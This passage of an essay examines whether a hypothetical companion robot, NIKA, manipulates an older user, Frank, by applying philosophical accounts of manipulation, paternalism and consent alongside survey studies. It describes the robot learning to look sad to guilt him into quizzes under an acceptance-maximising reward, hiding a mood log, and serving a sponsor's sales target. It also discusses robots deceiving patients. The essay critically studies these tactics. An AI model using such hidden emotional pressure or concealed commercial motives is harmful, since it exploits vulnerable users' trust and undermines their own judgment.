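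Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to picture what his colleagues will think. On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation if the buyer doesn't notice the appeal to his pride but not if he does, because Susser and colleagues say manipulators strictly succeed only when the target is unaware of what they are doing. Klenk objects that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the salesman does, not on how alert or lucky his customer is. The hidden-influence view also seems to give victims a duty to see through their manipulators, and would encourage governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

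An obvious reply is that trying to hide an influence is enough to make it manipulative. The salesman hoped the buyer wouldn't notice, so he acted manipulatively whether or not the buyer did. Klenk admits that this would solve the problem, but answers that some defenders of the view explicitly reject it, and that it would loosen the link between manipulation and the actual spread of hidden influence online. Neither answer is very strong, since a repair can be good even if the view's defenders don't want it. Defenders could also point out that "manipulate" is a success verb like "deceive", as Barnhill herself thinks. A lie that nobody believes deceives no one, but it is still a lie, and nobody blames the listener for it. Frank could similarly say that the company tried to manipulate him and failed.

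A design should be judged by what it attempts to hide, though, since a company can't take credit for Frank's alertness. It is therefore better to say that manipulation requires attempted hiding than that it requires successful hiding. But this still doesn't cover Janice's father, who doesn't try to hide anything. Anyone who thinks open guilt trips are manipulative has to conclude that manipulation doesn't require hiding, and that announcing the sad face isn't enough to stop it from being manipulative.

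Hiddenness is not sufficient for manipulation either. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation and affects you without your noticing. She isn't trying to hide anything, and she isn't manipulating you. A well-designed robot also constantly affects people without their noticing. NIKA may pass to the left of the coffee table, so that Frank passes to the right without thinking about it. If every unnoticed influence were manipulation, all seamless interaction would be manipulation, and calling something manipulation would no longer be a reason to worry about it. Klenk notes that defenders of the view present hiddenness only as a necessary condition, so the nurse is no objection to them. But critics of robots should not conclude that a robot manipulated a user just because she didn't notice its influence.

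### Leading someone into a mistake

Robert Noggle's trickery view focuses on what the manipulator is trying to do to the target's mind. In a 1996 paper, he argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions: people should attend to what is true and relevant, want what they believe they have most reason to want, and feel emotions that draw their attention to what matters most. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals as the manipulator understands them. Noggle compares this to moving her psychological levers away from the settings the manipulator thinks are right. The manipulator's own standards matter for the same reason that a liar's beliefs do, because someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood isn't lying.

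This explains why some emotional appeals are manipulative and others aren't. If you describe starving children in vivid detail because you think your friend cares too little about them, you are trying to bring her feelings closer to what you think they should be, so you aren't manipulating her. Barnhill, who thinks Noggle is nearly right, makes a similar point by comparing two people who bake cookies. One is selling a house and bakes them before a viewing because the smell makes visitors keener to buy. The other is a baker who puts a fresh tray by an open window to draw people into the shop with the smell. Only the house seller is manipulating, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house but quite a good reason to buy a cookie. Barnhill would narrow Noggle's definition by excluding lies and sheer intimidation. She would also require that the target fall short in a way that is typically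 against the target's own interests, or probably is in that situation.

On Noggle's definition, whether Mike's guilt trip is manipulation depends on how guilty he thinks Janice should feel. In Barnhill's draft, Mike really objects to the cost of a trip to Brazil, and he makes Janice feel guiltier than he thinks she should, which is trickery. In the published version he thinks her guilt is entirely fitting, so by that definition he isn't manipulating her, although Janice goes through much the same weekend. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, avoid this result by using objective standards instead of the manipulator's own. Without such standards, a designer who sincerely believed that Frank ought to feel bad about skipping his brain training could never manipulate him with guilt, which seems too generous to designers.

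Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives counterexamples in which the manipulator isn't trying to make anyone err. A husband who cooks terribly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made, and she may be right to eat it. A politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, so the voters believe true things for good reasons. A school cafeteria manager places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, and only wants them to eat well.

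Noggle has since addressed the cases that involve pressure with his 2025 "Mistake Account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. On this account, pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a mistake even if all their beliefs are true. This fits Frank if he gives in to the sad face while still thinking that he should have kept his afternoon free. It fits the cook's wife less well, because she could judge it best to eat a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself.

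### Getting round a person's reason

Many philosophers have thought that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and science-fiction brain control but almost no everyday manipulation, since even a guilt trip works through the target's thinking. In the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's more moderate version, an act is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

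*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that fits Sunstein's definition very well. A doctor doesn't want to spend scarce resources on a 90-year-old patient who insists on every available treatment. Nine out of ten people survive one of these treatments, but he tells her, truthfully, that one in ten do not, and she decides that it is too risky. Without lying to her or pressuring her, he has relied on the framing effect, a common bias that makes people react differently to the same figure when it is given as deaths instead of survivals. Her decision therefore depended on his wording, which gave her nothing to reflect on.

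The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's definition hard to apply. Graphic images of the dangers of smoking and a smart suit at a job interview both influence people without giving them much to think about, but few people would call either manipulative. As Klenk points out, the definition relies on a prior theory of which influences are appropriate. A designer who used the definition would have to decide how much reflection each choice deserves. Accepting a ten-minute quiz presumably deserves less than refusing medical treatment.

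Gorin raises the opposite objection, that people can manipulate others while fully engaging their reason. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You reasoned well throughout and benefited from his advice, but if you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you from the start. Gorin thinks a manipulator cares whether a reason works rather than whether it is good, so he will use good reasons whenever they work best.

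A company could use a companion robot in the same way, having it give Frank months of excellent advice about sleep and medication so that he will be ready to buy a subscription. Gorin's example counts strongly against the claim that manipulation must damage someone's reasoning. It is less of a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because the scheme works only if you don't know about the lie.

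### Pressure short of coercion

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms with her. NIKA's sad face works in almost the same way. It gives Frank no new reason to think a quiz would be good for him, but it makes refusing more unpleasant.

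A person can manipulate without applying pressure, as the doctor who quotes the death rate does. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, but even that claim may be too strong. Barnhill imagines two shoppers who grab the same $10 coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation rather than manipulation, because it overpowers the will instead of undermining the person's resistance from within.

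Joel Rudinow's 1978 solution was to count pressure as manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness of the target. On this view, it would matter whether NIKA's sad face works because Frank is lonely or soft-hearted, and whether the software selected it for that reason.

### Not caring whether the target sees a reason

Klenk thinks that tricks and pressure have something in common, which is that the manipulator doesn't care whether his method helps the target to see why she should do what he wants. On this indifference view, someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if two conditions hold:

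1. He aims to get her to do, think or feel something by means of a particular method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator can still believe that his target has excellent reasons to do what he wants. The cafeteria manager knows that salad is good for the pupils, but he puts it at the front because that gets them to take it, not because it teaches them anything. For Klenk, a picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason, as an argument can, if it helps the person respond to reasons she has. If Rachel looks sad because her father is neglecting himself, her face may show him something true that matters to him. NIKA's face is different because the software used it after arguments had failed, and would presumably have done so whatever Frank's reasons were.

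Klenk turns this into a counterfactual test. An influencer passes if she would have chosen a different method had this one revealed no reasons. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine can pass without caring about its readers, provided that she chose the poster because it explains those benefits. The hypocritical politician fails because she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had won more votes. Klenk also requires that the method actually reveal reasons. Read literally, this would make an honest doctor a manipulator if she explained a treatment so badly that her patient learned nothing, so the simpler condition about disregard seems preferable.

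The main worry about the indifference view is that it may cover too much. Barnhill thinks that asking someone out in a cute, flirtatious manner needn't be manipulative, but people don't usually flirt to reveal reasons, so the view would usually count it as manipulation. Klenk accepts such consequences. He thinks that lovers and parents often manipulate, sometimes legitimately, and that coercion may also be a form of manipulation. His position is coherent, but it means that calling NIKA manipulative in his sense is not by itself a criticism.

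### True reasons with something left out

The closest human parallel to a robot that hides its premises is a person who argues honestly but leaves out a relevant fact. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". In his example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against it. She thinks that he would be wrong to do so, and therefore doesn't mention them. Breakey argues that she manipulates Bob, even though everything she says is true and she sincerely believes her conclusion. His definition has five conditions:

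1. The persuader aims to persuade someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of some accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Suppose NIKA tells Frank that people of his age who do quizzes regularly get better at recalling words. The claim is true, and the designers believe that quizzes are good for him. But they also know of a trial in which participants got better at quizzes and at nothing else. They leave the trial out of the robot's script because they expect Frank to give it too much weight and stop doing quizzes. If Frank has no reason to suspect the omission, all five conditions hold.

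Whether such an omission is manipulative depends on the reason for it. Breakey allows people to put their best points first and to leave things out when time is short. Nor does he think Anna manipulates Bob if she skips the facts only to avoid a pointless digression. This matters for design because two companies could leave the same mood log out of the same conversation, one because users find the details tiresome and the other because test users who heard about the log turned down more quizzes. Only the second company, which feared refusals, is doing something like what Anna did.

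Lack of time is also a weak excuse for a companion robot, since NIKA talks to Frank every day. Breakey argues that in long or repeated discussions, the persuader eventually gets a chance to mention the evidence. Putting it in the fine print doesn't help if the purpose was to keep people from noticing it.

It is harder to say what Frank can reasonably expect. Judges tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence, and customers expect a salesman to push his products, so neither group ordinarily suffers rational manipulation. Breakey finds the case of doctors more ambiguous. Patients expect a doctor to concentrate on medical science, but they may also expect her to raise anything they would find relevant to their consent. A car dealer is in a similar position when her best friend asks which car to buy. In the sponsor case, NIKA is a companion, a coach and a salesman at once, but Frank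 knows only about the first two roles.

Noggle's original view does not easily count Anna's conduct as manipulation, because she thinks she is protecting Bob from a mistake, not leading him into one. The hidden-influence view more easily does, because her selection of facts works only while Bob is unaware of it. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is more worrying than a catchy jingle, because Bob cannot recover his objectivity by taking a deep breath and thinking carefully when Anna has already influenced which facts he has to work with.

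### When nobody planned it

Anna chose to leave out the facts, but a robot that writes its own rules, as NIKA does, can develop tactics that nobody chose. Designers of a hypothetical version of NIKA might give it a range of expressions without ever thinking of using a sad face to persuade anyone. They then train its policy, the learned rule that selects an action in each situation, to maximise the share of invitations that users accept. After enough refusals, the robot learns to look miserable. Nobody intended to make Frank feel guilty, and the software presumably has no intentions.

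According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people will find it unappealing to say either that manipulation never requires intention, or that it always does and so nobody has manipulated Frank. Some philosophers therefore say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". Others attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

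Some accounts of manipulation between humans already relax the requirement of intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate by aiming to get her way and being reckless about how she does it. This describes the designers of the compliance-maximising policy fairly well. They wanted Frank to say yes, and they left the method to a training process without checking what it might find.

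Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish intentional from unintentional manipulation by robots that adapt to individual users. Manipulation is intentional when designers build goals such as engagement or compliance into the system before anyone uses it. Unintentional manipulation emerges as the robot's behaviour and its model of the user affect each other. If the model gives too much weight to comfort or agreement, the robot presents things selectively, and users' responses to that selection become new data that seem to confirm the model. For example, a rehabilitation robot could come to avoid the difficult exercises a patient needs because the comfortable ones keep him engaged.

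However, designed and emergent steering overlap. The policy learned to use the sad face by itself, but only because someone had chosen accepted invitations as the measure of success. Andriella and colleagues warn that the metrics may be the risk, because a system that optimises engagement or acceptance pursues the same outcomes through which manipulation works. The sad face would look like an improvement on the company's charts. Their paper draws on workshops, expert debates and earlier literature, so it explains how robots could drift into such tactics but not how often they do.

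Designers choose what the policy maximises and which expressions it can use, so they are responsible for what they could have foreseen. The operator sees the results, and once its staff notice that acceptance rises whenever NIKA looks miserable, leaving the tactic in place is a decision, even if nobody planned it.

Engineers can also apply Klenk's counterfactual test to the policy without assuming it has a mind. They can check whether the policy would still select the sad face when the face shows Frank no reason to play. If training rewarded only acceptance, it almost certainly would. Klenk suggests using causal models to assess manipulation in roughly this way.

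### What each account implies for NIKA

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover everything people call manipulation. Felicia Ackerman thinks the concept depends on many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Applying the accounts separately is still useful, because their disagreements often point to a fact about the case that nobody has established. The verdicts in the table assume that Frank knows about the sensors, that nobody has told him about the log or the sponsor, and that the sad face appears only after he rejects NIKA's arguments.

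| Account | Sensor fusion | Mood log | Sad face | Sponsor's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No: Frank doesn't see the calculation, but it isn't steering his choices | Probably yes: the timing affects his answer, and he can't easily find out why NIKA comes when it does | Disputed: he sees the face but may not know that the software chose it to change his mind | Yes: he has no easy way to discover the sales motive |
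| Trickery (Noggle) | No: nobody is trying to lead him into a mistake | Disputed: no if the designers think the afternoon is a sensible time to ask, yes if they think it is when he chooses badly | Yes, if the designers think there is nobody for him to feel sorry for | Yes: the company relies on his mistaking a sales pitch for disinterested advice |
| Under-engaging reason (Sunstein) | No: there is no decision for him to reflect on | Disputed: the timing gives him nothing to think about, but he can still consider the invitation | Yes: an emotional display replaces arguments that he has already rejected | Probably yes: he deliberates without a fact he would want to weigh |
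| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No: it makes no choice harder | No: a well-timed invitation is no harder to refuse, unless NIKA keeps repeating it | Yes: refusing now means disappointing a companion | No, unless NIKA nags him to buy |
| Indifference (Klenk) | No: it is not a method of influencing him | Disputed: yes if the software keeps whatever timing wins most acceptances, no if it looks for times when he can judge the invitation well | Yes: the software would use the face whether or not it showed him a reason | Yes: the sales target selects games and moments for what they sell |

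Under all the accounts, hiding sensor fusion from Frank is not manipulation, because combining camera and microphone readings is not a way of getting him to do anything. That would change if the designers hid the details to influence a choice, for example because they expected him to switch off the microphones if he knew their range.

The sad face counts as manipulation on every account except possibly hidden influence. That account applies only if Frank doesn't realise that the software selects the expression to change his mind, and one would have to ask him to find out. If he does realise it, he is in the same position as Janice. Explaining the face to him would mean the influence was no longer hidden, but it might not remove the pressure. The face would not count as trickery if the designers sincerely believed that NIKA was disappointed and that Frank ought to feel sorry for it, but few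 engineers would say they believe this.

The sponsor's target counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account. Most defenders of that account never meant it to cover tricks, so its exclusion is unsurprising. Sunstein's verdict is the least certain, and it depends on whether Frank would have thought about the invitations differently if he had known who was paying. Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's reflective interests. The sponsor case is the clearest of the four on that definition, and the sad face is debatable because Frank might be glad afterwards that he had exercised his memory.

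The accounts disagree most about the mood log. Some of the missing facts are in the company's files, such as what the software rewards and why the designers left the log out of the conversation. The company could also test whether hiding the log affects users' answers, by having NIKA tell some users, "I've come now because you usually say no in the morning", and comparing how often they and other users accept. If the users who were told accepted much less often, hiding the log had helped persuade the others. If they accepted just as often, hiding it made little difference, but the company could still be manipulating users on Klenk's account, since the advertisements worked on Zaire even though she understood them.

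Whether the timing is manipulative also depends on Frank's state in the afternoon. If he is more alert then and better able to decide whether he wants a quiz, the timing helps him use his own judgment. If by four o'clock he is so tired and lonely that he will say yes to anything that talks to him, the software has learned to exploit a weakness.

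## Judging whether hidden steering can be justified

NIKA's designers could admit that the robot steers Frank without his knowledge and still defend it, on the ground that brain training is good for him. This is a paternalistic defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an entry by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, suggests that someone acts paternalistically towards another person, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

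1. The act or omission interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. She has not consented to it.
3. He does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Hiding things can meet the first condition, because Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. The second condition doesn't require the person to have objected, since she may not know what is happening. NIKA's silent mood log could therefore be paternalistic even though Frank has never complained about it. The sponsor's target fails the third condition, because a company that steers Frank towards a purchase isn't acting only for his good. It cannot use this defence, however healthy the puzzles are. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict for acts with several motives, but a looser version would at most excuse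 the invitations that NIKA would have made without the sponsor.

Weak paternalists would interfere only with the means people choose, and only when those means are likely to defeat those people's own ends. If you value safety above convenience, they may make you wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the wind in his hair to being safer.

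Fronemann and colleagues call a robot's paternalism weak if it steers the user towards goals she has explicitly voiced, and strong if it steers her towards goals she doesn't embrace. They would rule out strong paternalism in robot design. They also criticise designers who too readily assume what is best for a user, but they come close to doing this themselves when they assume that Frank shares the goals for which he got the robot. His profile records that he would benefit from brain training and that he likes games, but neither entry means he has said he wants to train his brain. He could badly want to stay in his own home and still think quizzes are a waste of time.

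A designer might answer that Frank would want the training if he thought about it properly. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judgments that are mistaken by a standard within the person's point of view, which can include her "true" or "ideal" self, from judgments that are mistaken only by an outside standard. The distinction is useful, but an ideal Frank is easy to invent, so designers who appeal to him should be able to point to something the actual Frank has said or done.

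### Force, alignment and visible reasons

Fronemann and colleagues argue that whether weak paternalism is acceptable depends on how strong the robot's influence is and how closely its actions match the preferences the user has voiced. They add that the user needs to see this match, not just the designers. If Frank can't see why NIKA is insisting, the robot is still a black box to him, so it should make its reasons as clear as possible.

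The reminder is easy to justify, provided Frank once said he wanted a daily quiz to keep his mind active. It puts hardly any pressure on him, and NIKA can give the reason at the same time by mentioning what he said.

The arguments are a little harder to defend because Frank has just said no. Fronemann and colleagues accept them as weak paternalism, since persuasion is a mild force and serves a goal he has voiced. But honest arguments are probably not paternalistic at all, because they leave the decision to him, and Fronemann and colleagues themselves say that paternalism works through manipulation or coercion. Persistence is the bigger problem, because one good argument treats Frank as someone who can weigh reasons, but repeated arguments in his own home become nagging.

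The sad face isn't justified even if Frank shares the goal. It puts strong emotional pressure on him, and he can't assess it as a motivational strategy because he doesn't know that it is one. The designers can't infer from his wish to stay mentally fit which methods he would accept. Fronemann and colleagues also think that the severity of a manipulation must be proportionate to its benefit, and Frank loses very little by skipping a quiz. A designer could reply that skipped quizzes add up over a year, but the emotional pressure from repeated sad faces adds up too.

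The test gives less guidance about milder displays, such as a slight droop of NIKA's head. Fronemann and colleagues don't say exactly how much emotional force is too much. They think it depends on the context and on how well the user understands robots, and they advise designers to err on the side of caution.

### When Frank has changed his mind

Fronemann and colleagues point out that Frank's long-term goals may have changed since he voiced his preference, or that something else may matter more to him today. NIKA's records can't show whether a refusal is a lapse or a new decision, so the researchers want the robot to leave him alone and try again later. If he keeps refusing, it should ask whether he actually enjoys the quiz and tell him how to correct its information about him. Even in severe cases of non-compliance, it should inform a trusted third party rather than put strong emotional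 pressure on him.

This last step makes sense for heart medication, but it is hard to imagine that skipping quizzes would ever be serious enough to justify it. Telling Rachel would also mean sharing a record of her father's refusals, and knowing that this could happen might put more pressure on Frank than any facial expression. He should therefore choose in advance whom NIKA may tell and about what, and the robot should never say "I'll have to tell Rachel" to motivate him.

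### Human carers and permissible lies

Human carers also steer people for their own good. Fronemann and colleagues cite authors who think that strong paternalism is common in care homes, and reply that robots lack the judgment, empathy and professional knowledge such decisions need. This reply gets weaker as robots improve. A more convincing reply is that a common practice may still be wrong, and that human carers are subject to strict limits too. In a 2015 thesis on deception by caregivers, Abdool allows them to deceive patients only in unusual circumstances. They must consider the patient's mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust, and there must be no plausible alternative with a better balance of benefit and harm. The sad face would fail this standard even if a nurse used it, because she could come back at five o'clock instead. A nurse who sulked at Frank every day would also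 have to put up with his reaction, whereas NIKA can repeat the tactic indefinitely without suffering any consequences.

In medicine, deception sometimes seems right. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, argues that a robot may deceive a patient if the deception meets four criteria, and that deception is sometimes even morally indicated. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), however, discuss a published principle that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. They call it a step in the right direction but want a more detailed account of when deception is wrong and who is responsible for it.

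The robot that tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon is probably the most sympathetic example. Rosero and colleagues wrote the story so that the truth might bring back painful memories, silence would only make her ask again, and the robot could not call her doctor every time. None of this applies to Frank, who can understand the truth about the sad face and would hardly be distressed by it. The lie to Maria also protects her mood without getting her to do anything, while NIKA's face is meant to change a decision.

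### What people accept

Surveys suggest that people's tolerance of deception depends on what could go wrong. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) compared two situations in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. In the first, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep her engaged. In the second, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and the opponent could let the child win by playing badly or allowing cheating. The researchers collected 100 valid responses from lay people in January 2020 and responses from 22 of the 30 ethics experts they invited that February.

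The lay people gave their own opinions. The experts applied five ethical theories and could answer that they were uncertain. They did so in 22% of answers about the pills and 38% of answers about the game. Chen and colleagues excluded those answers, then tested whether respondents judged deception differently in the two situations. They compared the situations first when the learner had made one mistake, and again when the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. The learners were frustrated in both versions.

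| Basis of the answers | p-value after one mistake | p-value after poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people's own morality | 0.0553 | 0.0000 (rounded) |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

Differences with a p-value below 0.05 counted as significant, and in every such case respondents were stricter about the pills. Only the ethics of care showed a significant difference after one mistake, while all except social justice theory did after poor performance.

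These p-values show whether judgments of the two situations differed, not how many people accepted deception. With twelve tests, some low values could be due to chance. A standard correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and only lay morality, utilitarianism and the ethics of care would then pass, all after poor performance. The expert results that missed the threshold don't show much, because so few experts took part. The design also can't separate the effects of the task's risk from those of the learner's age.

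Cruz, Chen and colleagues partly fixed this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* by adding a Connect Four game with a 70-year-old. They ran three surveys in early 2023, with 86, 82 and 78 respondents. When the deceiver was human, deception was judged acceptable in 24% of answers about pill-sorting and 62% of answers about the game. The figures were 14% and 60% for a robot described in text, and 23% and 52% for a robot also shown on video. People who rejected deception in pill-sorting most often said that mistakes could be fatal, but Cruz and colleagues warn that the scenarios differ in more than risk. Their respondents were also about 40 on average, so the results are weak evidence of how people of Frank's age would feel.

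A quiz is closer to Connect Four than to pill-sorting, so many people might not mind if NIKA let Frank win now and then. But in that case he would already have chosen to play, and the surveys don't show that people would accept a robot that deceives him into a game he has just declined. Some respondents also called letting the 70-year-old win insulting and patronising.

### When openness would spoil the effect

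A helpful influence can still work after designers explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option was just as effective when people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. If NIKA's designers worry that explaining an influence will weaken it, they should test whether it does before using that worry as a reason to hide the influence.

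If disclosing an influence would make it fail, the reason matters. Dworkin suggests that an influence limits a person's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her choices. Suppose NIKA tells Frank that it mentions Rachel because this makes him more likely to play, and he tells it to stop. The influence has failed because he doesn't want it, which is a reason to give it up rather than to have kept it secret.

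A rehabilitation system that Cruz and colleagues describe is harder to judge. It showed people less effort than they were making, so that they tried harder and recovered better. A patient might approve of this trick, but it might not help her once she knew the true figures. The best solution is probably to ask her beforehand to agree that the display may sometimes be inaccurate, without telling her when, if this helps her recovery. People in a drug trial similarly agree that they may get a placebo.

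### Consent in advance

Frank could give NIKA permission in a similar way. Suppose he says in the first week, "If I get lazy, don't let me off. Lay it on thick." The robot's later pressure would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because Frank has consented to it. People often make such arrangements with themselves. In the Save More Tomorrow savings scheme, employees commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into a pension. People are more willing to give up part of a future rise than part of their current pay.

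Advance consent can justify a lot, but it has to cover the method as well as the goal. Frank's wish to stay sharp does not give the robot permission to make him feel guilty. He also needs an easy way to withdraw his consent, since his refusal today may mean he has changed his mind about the whole arrangement. If he has asked for the sad face, knows it is a routine and can end it with a word, there is little to object to.

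Designers might instead appeal to hypothetical consent. Dworkin describes a contractualist view on which paternalism is justified if we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. Most of us would probably agree to compulsory seat belts, because we know we give too little weight to future benefits. It is much less likely that we would all agree to let a companion feign grief over a quiz, and there is little reason to guess what Frank would agree to, since NIKA can ask him.

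### Why informed consent can fail

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that people can have accurate information about a social robot and still fail to give meaningful consent. One reason is that they may not understand the information they receive. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. Another reason is that a robot's appearance doesn't match its abilities. A lifelike face and voice can keep triggering people's social instincts even after someone has explained that only software is behind them.

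The robot can also influence the decision itself. People tend to see a computer's advice as less biased than a human's, and a social robot combines this authority with the trust and sense of obligation they feel towards a companion. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants did menial tasks and knew that they could stop at any time. Whenever they tried to stop, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some gave in despite recognising the robot's limits as a machine, explaining that they didn't think it could respond to anything unexpected.

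The experiment is good evidence that a right to refuse may not protect people much while a robot is pressing them. It is weaker evidence that this effect is particular to robots, since people also obey human experimenters. Berzuk and colleagues make the broader claim that all social robots are deceptive to some degree, which Danaher would dispute. Their claim would mean that nobody could agree to live with a social robot if any deception ruled out consent, but their recommendations are more moderate. They recommend that designers try to confine any mismatch between a robot's appearance and its abilities to matters irrelevant to the user's consent, and avoid designs that compromise her decision about whether to interact with the robot.

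NIKA should therefore ask for permission in its plainest manner and not look disappointed if Frank says no. It might be better still for a person to go through the choices with him while the robot is switched off. Asking in small steps as each question comes up would make the information easier to understand but wouldn't remove the pressure.

Consent shouldn't be Frank's only protection, either. Berzuk and colleagues, who write from a Canadian legal perspective, point out that bars have a legal duty to take steps to keep customers safe because they profit from selling alcohol, which lowers people's inhibitions. They think companies that profit from lowering users' guard with a friendly robot should be held to a standard that reflects the risk they create.

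### Dementia and children

Berzuk and colleagues prefer Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo's view that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that designers can create it, whereas the law tends to treat it as something a person either has or lacks. Their view fits Frank, who is a bit forgetful but can still make his own decisions. If NIKA says, "You asked me to remind you", he may not remember whether he did, so he needs some way to check.

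Dementia makes this much harder. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024), a review of robotic coaching for older adults, notes that people with neurocognitive disorders may not realise that a human is guiding a robot, may take its displays of emotion for real feelings, or may think it is a living animal. Someone who believes that NIKA is really heartbroken can't assess its sadness as a tactic, and she may forget any explanation by the next day. Designers can then no longer rely on the robot explaining its reasons to her, so they should allow it less emotional force than they would with Frank.

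A relative may have to consent for a person with dementia, but families don't always welcome deception. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025), older people, relatives and professional carers objected to the idea of giving the robot Pepper a loved one's voice. One older participant said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Another participant did not want his father to feel that Pepper was his son. What a person said before her dementia advanced is probably the best guide to what she would have accepted, but if the robot frightens or annoys her now, it should stop.

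John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a sane adult for her own good must justify it, but that when the person is a child, those who object to the interference must justify their objection. Parents therefore routinely steer children towards goals the children don't yet have. Doing the same to Frank would be strong paternalism. But the company that makes the robot does not have a parent's authority.

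Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which a boy with autism spent about 15 minutes with a small humanoid robot called NAO. He showed fewer autism-related behaviours than in his classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. Parents who hope for such benefits may feel they have to accept a company's terms. Explaining the robot to the parents doesn't mean that the child understands it, and he may tell it secrets without realising that it is recording them. Because such a robot is meant to change the child's behaviour, Berzuk and colleagues want someone to monitor carefully how far the change goes.

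## Weighing efficiency against disclosure

Designers can also defend concealment by arguing that a person and a robot work better together when the robot withholds some information, so openness would deprive Frank of something he wants. This argument doesn't require designers to claim they know what is good for him. Researchers have tested versions of it with economic games, driving tasks, building blocks and medical robots. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured different outcomes.

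*Task performance* is how well the person and the robot do what they set out to do, such as building a tall tower. *Trust* is the person's willingness to rely on the robot, which can be too high or too low. *Comfort* is how at ease the person feels. *Control* is whether the person understands enough to correct the robot, refuse it or use it for their own purposes. Disclosure can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, if Frank asks for tea and NIKA mentions that it heard "key", he may trust its hearing less and find the exchange tiresome, but he can repeat himself and get his tea.

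*Robot transparency, trust and utility* (2016), an early look at the literature, found that transparency, trust and utility are related in complex ways, especially outside industry, where the effects vary with the robot's purpose. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) reached much the same conclusion in *Robots and Transparency*. In some experiments, transparency barely changed how people judged a robot's competence or assigned credit and blame, while in others it lowered their opinion of the robot.

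### Cooperation with a bot that admits to being one

The best-known evidence that disclosure can reduce efficiency comes from Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. Participants played at least 50 rounds with the same partner, so each player could reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

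The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through the crowdsourcing site MTurk. Of the 350 who played against another human, 170 knew their partner was human and 180 believed it was a bot. Of the 348 who played against a bot, 188 knew it was a bot and 160 believed it was human. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

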